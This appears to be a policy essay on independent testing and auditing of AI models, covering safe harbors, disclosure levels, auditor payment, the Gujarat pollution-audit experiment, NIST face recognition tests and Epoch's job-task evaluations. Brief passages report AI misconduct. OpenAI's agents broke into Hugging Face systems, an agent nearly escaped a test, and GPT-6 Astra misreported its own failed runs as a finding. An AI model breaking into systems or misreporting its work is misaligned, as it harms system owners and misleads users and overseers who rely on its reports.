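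In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for outside researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Developers would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find, and not to suspend their accounts. A university or another trusted body could vouch for researchers in advance, or the developer could offer a fair appeal after a suspension. The second promise might have helped Reid Southen, whom Midjourney banned while he was testing its image generator.

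*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests putting a similar promise in the contract when a developer invites evaluators into its offices. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, already recommends that organizations make this promise to people who look for security flaws. But a contract binds only the parties to it, so it can't stop a customer from suing.

In 2024, supporters of AI safety research also requested an exemption from the US copyright law that forbids getting around technical locks on copyrighted works. The Librarian of Congress refused it that October. The Copyright Office had concluded that the researchers' problems came mostly from the companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change.

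*That Was Close! Reward Reporting of Cybersecurity “Near Misses”* proposes a system like aviation's for companies to report computer security near misses. It also discusses how fear of lawsuits and regulators discourages firms from sharing what went wrong. Such a system could cover an AI agent that almost escaped from a test.

Some protections for companies are already law. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans certain uses of AI, such as intentional discrimination. A company can defend itself by showing that it discovered its violation through testing, including deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave. Utah can agree to give companies that join its AI testing program lower fines and time to correct violations. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows the official guidance in a supervised trial, called a regulatory sandbox,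 pays no fine for breaking the Act during the trial, but it remains liable for harm to others. California exempts developers' reports of serious safety incidents from public records requests.

These laws give developers more reason to look for illegal or dangerous behavior, but none protects them from losing customers after a mediocre score.

### What evaluators inside a company could publish

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, sets out four levels of public disclosure. It assumes that evaluators always give the developer their full findings in private.

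| What the public is told | What the developer gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | Findings it can use to fix problems, with the least risk to its reputation and secrets | No way of knowing that the review took place |
| **That a review took place** | Some credit for accepting scrutiny | The developer's name, the dates and the purpose, which readers might mistake for a clean result |
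| **A summary** | Less work and less exposure of sensitive detail than a full report | The main findings, recommendations and limits of the review, without detailed evidence |
| **A detailed report** | More credibility if the findings are good, and more exposure if they are bad | The methods and evidence, so that outsiders can judge the conclusions |

The paper recommends detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could correct factual errors and remove narrowly defined types of sensitive information. The evaluators would keep control of the text and say whether the removals affected their conclusions.

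Companies may be willing to accept less than this. In July and August 2026, the testing organizations METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They published a detailed report, but their agreement let OpenAI remove almost any nonpublic information.

Even narrow redaction rights can lead to disputes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed letting developers remove commercially sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavorable. A low programming score could be both commercially sensitive and unfavorable. As a compromise, evaluators could withhold the exact score but say whether it supported the developer's public claims.

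The agreement could also let the developer block the findings, as long as the public learned that a review had happened. This exit clause might persuade a nervous developer to take part, but it would protect the developer best when buyers weren't paying attention. Buyers who noticed a blocked report would suspect bad news, much as they did in the earlier model when they could see that a developer had run a test.

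Private findings may not stay private. A US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could also order the release of an AI evaluator's notes. A developer that volunteers for a review could therefore create evidence against itself that a rival avoids by refusing.

### Does confidentiality leave buyers misled?

The main objection to all these protections is that a developer could run a test, learn that its product is worse than advertised, and go on selling it at the same price. Confidential reports can still be useful because they give regulators and engineers a chance to act, and in Ding's model a confidential channel also made rivals less likely to race. But unless the protection had limits, buyers would keep overpaying for the product.

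**Time limits.** In the worked example where marketing led buyers to overpay by 20, a developer could spend 5 to raise a weak product's score by 20. But if it had to publish immediately, it would still lose 12.5 by testing, so it wouldn't test.

If the developer can keep the result private for the first half of the product's time on sale, it loses only 7.5 by testing. That is still a loss, so it would need a legal duty or an added reward to run the test. If it makes the repair at once, buyers overpay by 10 in the first half and by nothing in the second, or by 5 on average, which leaves them much better off than if nobody had tested. If the result stays private for more than three-quarters of the product's time on sale, the repair costs more than it earns, so the developer won't make it.

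AI models don't stay current for long. Moonshot replaced Kimi K3 about three months after the British and American institutes tested it. The 90-day delay common for disclosing security flaws would have kept the score private for almost all of K3's remaining time as the company's latest model. A limit based on how long a model is expected to be on sale would work better than a fixed number of months.

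**Aggregate publication.** A regulator could collect test results confidentially and publish only the overall figures. Starting in 2027, California must do this for serious safety incidents. In the worked example, buyers who learned that products average 50 would stop paying 70 for an untested one, even though the regulator had not named any developer. Testing and immediately publishing the result would then be worth 7.5 to a developer instead of costing it 12.5.

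If the regulator published only the developers' average score, buyers still wouldn't know which products were bad. The average would also be too high if only confident developers sent in results, so the regulator would need a representative sample or compulsory reports. And when there are few firms, each can learn a lot about the others from the average. If five developers average 60, one that scored 80 can work out that the other four averaged 55.

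A safe harbor could protect the report of a bad result without protecting false advertising. A developer whose private test showed 60% accuracy could keep the figure confidential, but it would have to stop claiming 95%. If it didn't, the test could be used to prove that it knew the claim was false. This follows the aviation rule, which protects inadvertent mistakes but not deliberate ones. A regulator could also copy EPA by waiving the fine for an old claim that the developer corrected promptly, while requiring the developer to refund customers who had relied on the claim.

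Under this limit, a developer that never tested could say that it honestly believed its advertising, so the rule would penalize firms for testing. Regulators can avoid this by treating unsupported claims as harshly as claims that a test has contradicted. The law behind the DoNotPay case already covers unsupported claims, so the main task is to enforce it against developers that haven't tested. Buyers would still have no protection against vague slogans such as "our most capable model yet," which a developer can repeat truthfully after almost any result.

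## Testers and tests that the developer does not choose

Regulators can act against unsupported claims only if somebody tests those claims. An outside tester could do this, but if the developer picks and pays the tester, limits what it may examine and can replace it the next year, a tester that reports shortfalls may lose work to one that doesn't. Testers can foresee this, so the developer doesn't have to ask for a lenient report.

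This arrangement gives the developer several separate choices, and someone else could make each of them.

| Choice | How a developer could use it to avoid a bad result | Who could make it instead |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester** | Hire one known for lenient reports | A regulator, by drawing lots from an approved list |
| **Test** | Pick tasks that its model already does well | The tester or an expert body |
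| **Model version** | Submit a build that customers never get | The tester, by also buying access as a customer |
| **Effort** | Allow little time or few attempts on a test of dangerous capabilities | The tester, above a minimum that a regulator sets |
| **Fee** | Pay more to testers it likes | A fund that pays every tester at the same rate |
| **Publication** | Require its consent, then refuse it | The tester, once the developer has corrected factual errors |

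Several of these choices mattered when OpenAI tested its o3 model on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics questions that the research organization Epoch AI had written with outside mathematicians. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about a quarter of the problems. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the work and could see most of the questions and answers, which some of the mathematicians hadn't known. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved only about 10%. OpenAI had probably used a different version of o3 and more computing power, and Epoch had changed the set of questions. OpenAI's original chart also showed a lower score close to Epoch's, so the company had not hidden the weaker result.

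### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when the tested firm loses these choices comes from factories. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to undergo a yearly audit. Auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and send a report to the state regulator. As safeguards, no auditor could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and one that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

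Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different auditing system in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They already had reason to doubt the existing one. Plants paid about $480 for an audit that should have cost around $800 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

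- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

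Near the end, the colleges also checked some of the plants that had stayed in the old system, without warning the plants' auditors that this might happen. The figures below are approximate and cover eight pollutants.

| | Auditors' readings within the legal limit | Repeat readings within the limit | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old system** | 85% | 56% | 29 |
| **New system** | 67% | 62% | 5 |

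The new system therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. The old system's reports were especially inaccurate for particles from boiler chimneys. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit, but 59% of the repeat readings exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings.

Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time. They reported higher pollution at the plants under the new system, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest auditors.

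Average pollution was also lower at plants in the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The size of the effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

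The regulator's penalties probably explain why only the dirtiest plants responded. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where they found pollution at less than 1.5 times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 more per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, although they call these figures tentative. They tested the four parts as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed, but reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect. Two years may also have been too short for auditors and the colleges to start colluding. The new system did not persuade more plants to take part, and in both groups roughly 30% filed no audit in a typical year.

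### Which parts would work for AI?

Regulators can deter false reports more effectively by both assigning testers and repeating some of their tests. Suppose a tester would lose $500,000 of future work from a developer by reporting a bad result. A regulator repeats 20% of tests, and a tester caught giving a false result loses other business worth $2 million. A false report then saves the tester $500,000 and costs it $400,000 on average, so the tester gains by lying. If the regulator assigns the tester, a bad result no longer costs the tester any work, so a much smaller penalty is enough to keep the tester honest.

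An AI test should be easier to repeat than a factory pollution test, because pollution changes from day to day, while a second tester can examine exactly the same model if the developer keeps it available. But pollution auditors all use a standard method, while two honest AI testers can get very different scores because one has better prompts or tools. If a regulator paid testers a bonus for agreeing, both could earn it by making the same weak effort. For dangerous capabilities, it would be better to reward a tester for demonstrating an ability the other missed, for example with a working attack on a test network, which is hard to fake.

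Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, but few organizations can test the leading AI models. A tester also needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in markets like this. A regulator could assign a tester for three years and then replace it regardless of what it found.

The plants knew when their auditors were coming, so they could turn on pollution controls for the day. A developer could similarly give testers a specially prepared model. A second tester could buy access as an ordinary customer, without telling the developer, and repeat some of the tests. Stronger safeguards on the public version might change the scores, so the tester would mainly repeat harmless tasks such as programming.

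Honest reports also have little effect unless someone acts on them. A developer whose model is somewhat worse than advertised may have little to fear from an accurate score if customers don't read it, as was true of plants whose accurate readings were slightly over the limit.

### Official face recognition tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested face recognition software since the early 2000s. Companies take part voluntarily and pay no fee. NIST runs their software on its own computers, using photographs the companies have never seen, such as police mugshots and visa photos. It then publishes the error rates under each company's name. All the companies therefore take the same test, and none can withhold a poor score once NIST has published it.

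In December 2019 NIST published a study of 189 facial recognition algorithms from 99 developers. Many were 10 to 100 times more likely to confuse two different people if those people were Asian or African American than if they were white. Companies still kept submitting software, and by October 2021 *The New York Times* counted more than 200 vendors in NIST's main test.

This looks a lot like unraveling. Testing costs little, anyone can see which companies have not taken part, and government customers often look at the rankings. Even companies with mediocre software may do better by publishing a score than by leaving buyers to guess. But some companies take part for other reasons, such as learning where their software fails.

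Unraveling was also incomplete. Amazon sold its Rekognition service to police but did not submit it for the 2019 study, saying that the service ran in the cloud and could not easily be sent to NIST for testing. Microsoft also sold face recognition through the cloud, yet it submitted an algorithm. Amazon may have feared a bad ranking, or it may have decided that submitting wasn't worth the effort because it already had plenty of cloud customers.

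Clearview AI, which searches billions of photographs collected from the internet, sold its software to police for years before entering a NIST test in 2021. During that time, it cited a 2019 test in which a panel it had chosen rated the software 100% accurate. In the NIST test, Clearview ranked among the top ten. A police department that had concluded from the missing NIST score that the software was poor might have been wrong, although the software could have improved in the meantime.

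That first test measured whether the software could match two photographs of the same person. Police mostly use Clearview for a harder task, finding an unknown person among billions of photographs. Companies can also send NIST a prototype that they don't sell. An official score is therefore useful to a buyer only if the test resembles the buyer's use and the tested software is the software the buyer would get.

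### What official AI institutes control

CAISI, the American institute that tested Kimi K3, is part of NIST. It didn't need the developer's permission for that test, because Kimi K3 is an open-weight model.

With closed models, CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, have less control. They choose the tests and how much effort to put in, and taxpayers fund them, so they don't lose a client over a bad result. But before release they can test only what a developer gives them, and AISI didn't get Mythos 5.1. After release they can use the public version, but its safeguards may keep them from seeing what the model can do.

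The institutes already have demanding tests of hacking, safeguards and harmful tendencies, so the main obstacle to testing a leading closed model is often getting access to the right version. The European Commission is in a stronger position because it has the legal power to run its own tests.

### Assurance levels for private auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes giving private auditors access to confidential information so that they can check developers' claims about safety and security. The auditors would examine a developer's models and the company as a whole, including how it uses AI internally and makes decisions about safety. The paper defines four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

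| Level | What it involves | Status in the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | The best of current practice, which relies heavily on what the company provides | Starting point for all developers of leading models |
| **AAL-2** | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at its risks | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| **AAL-3** | Fewer assumptions and wider checks of systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
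| **AAL-4** | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An auditor at the first level could confirm that a developer's published scores were accurate without finding out that the developer had run the test 27 times. To detect the repeated runs, the auditor would need internal records and some assurance that they were complete. Because the highest levels are not yet feasible, no current audit can fully rule out that a determined developer has hidden a result.

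The proposal would also make auditors more independent. They would disclose their financial ties to developers and work under standard terms, so that a company couldn't shop around for a favorable auditor. Anyone moving between a developer and an auditor would have to observe a waiting period. Auditors could choose their own measures, and developers could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The proposal would also create a body to supervise the auditors, modeled on the one that oversees accountants of US public companies.

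Payment remains the weak point. The proposal calls for urgent work on alternatives to developers paying their auditors, but it would let auditing start before any are in place. Gujarat's old system also had technical standards and limits on repeat business, but these failed while the plants chose and paid the auditors. Paying auditors from a common fund would be a stronger protection. A levy of 0.01% of revenue would raise $2 million a year from a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue.

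Some of the paper's contributors work for organizations that test AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and would probably gain business if audits became common, so the price and scope of the audits they recommend deserve a close look. The proposal also concentrates on safety and security. It would cover an unreliable model, but a safe and dependable one could pass an audit without customers learning that it was mediocre.

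### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

An outside group can avoid most of these problems by testing public models on tasks it knows well. In 2026 Epoch, the organization behind FrontierMath, began testing whether AI could do the jobs of Epoch's own employees. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026, *The Epoch Brief*), in the October round Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles.

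For *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch wrote a list of requirements for grading each task, based on what it expects from a human employee. A score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to hand the task to the model. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it.

A partial score can mislead, as one mistake by GPT-6 Astra shows. Epoch asked it to run a small experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra gave those models too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A customer who didn't check the setup might have believed it.

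*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November results for six recent models. None met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of an outside contractor at analyzing a data center. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on the index that Epoch compiles from standard benchmarks. A buyer who looked only at the index would have missed this 17-point difference.

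Whether these results count as shortfalls depends on what the developers had claimed. OpenAI advertised GPT-6 Astra as able to conduct online research, analyze scientific data and make plots, and reported a score of 72.6% on a computer-use test. It didn't say that the model could replace a researcher at Epoch. Epoch's results show that customers should check the model's work, but they don't prove the advertising false, because a model can analyze data and still make a serious mistake in one experiment.

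The test is also small. If 11 tasks count equally, a model that goes from complete failure to complete success on one gains nine points. All the tasks come from a single research organization, so the ranking may not hold for a hospital or a law firm. Epoch's staff were judging whether software could do their own jobs, which could have made them strict. But they dropped a basic charting task from the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

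Other outside tests have also found large gaps between AI and skilled people. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the models hadn't seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. This result is early and based on only one technique, but it is relevant to companies' claims that they are building automated AI researchers.

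The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, using real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video animation. Human judges compare the AI's output with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best system scored only 2.5% when the index began, so a poor result can go out of date quickly.

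### Cost, leaks and capture

These tests cost more than automatically graded exams. Epoch grades its tasks by hand, and the freelance index needs a professional's finished work for every project. Owen and Bye's test used thousands of dollars of computing. Testers could save money by having AI models grade the work, but Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Tests may also need replacing more often. In the title of their November study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure."

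Secret tests can leak. NIST keeps its photographs on its own computers, so companies can't easily copy them. A tester of a closed AI model usually has to send its questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them and train its next model on them. A contract can forbid this, but the tester would struggle to detect a breach. The tester could instead use each question only once, which is expensive, or run the model on computers that neither side can secretly monitor. Developers would worry that the model might be stolen from those computers, and a government institute with secure facilities could probably reassure them more easily than a small nonprofit could.

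Testers can also come to depend on the companies they test. A central fund removes the dependence on fees, but a tester may still need early access, free computing or future jobs for its staff. A government institute can face political pressure, as when the White House asked American developers to delay giving AISI their models. Such ties don't prove that a result is biased. Dan Hendrycks, who leads the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI, but anyone can compare the freelance index with other tests. Disclosing these ties helps readers decide which results need a second check.

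If every buyer relies on one official test, developers will train for the skills it measures, and a mistake in its design will affect the whole market. Such mistakes may be common. Epoch reviewed eight AI benchmarks for its October update and verified only one. It judged three to be flawed and found too little information to assess the other four.

A regulator could reduce this risk by accepting several tests from different organizations and replacing some of the tasks each year. It would need to keep a few secret tasks unchanged so that it could still compare new models with old ones. If it accepted several tests, developers could choose the one that suited them best, unless the regulator assigned the tests as well as the testers.
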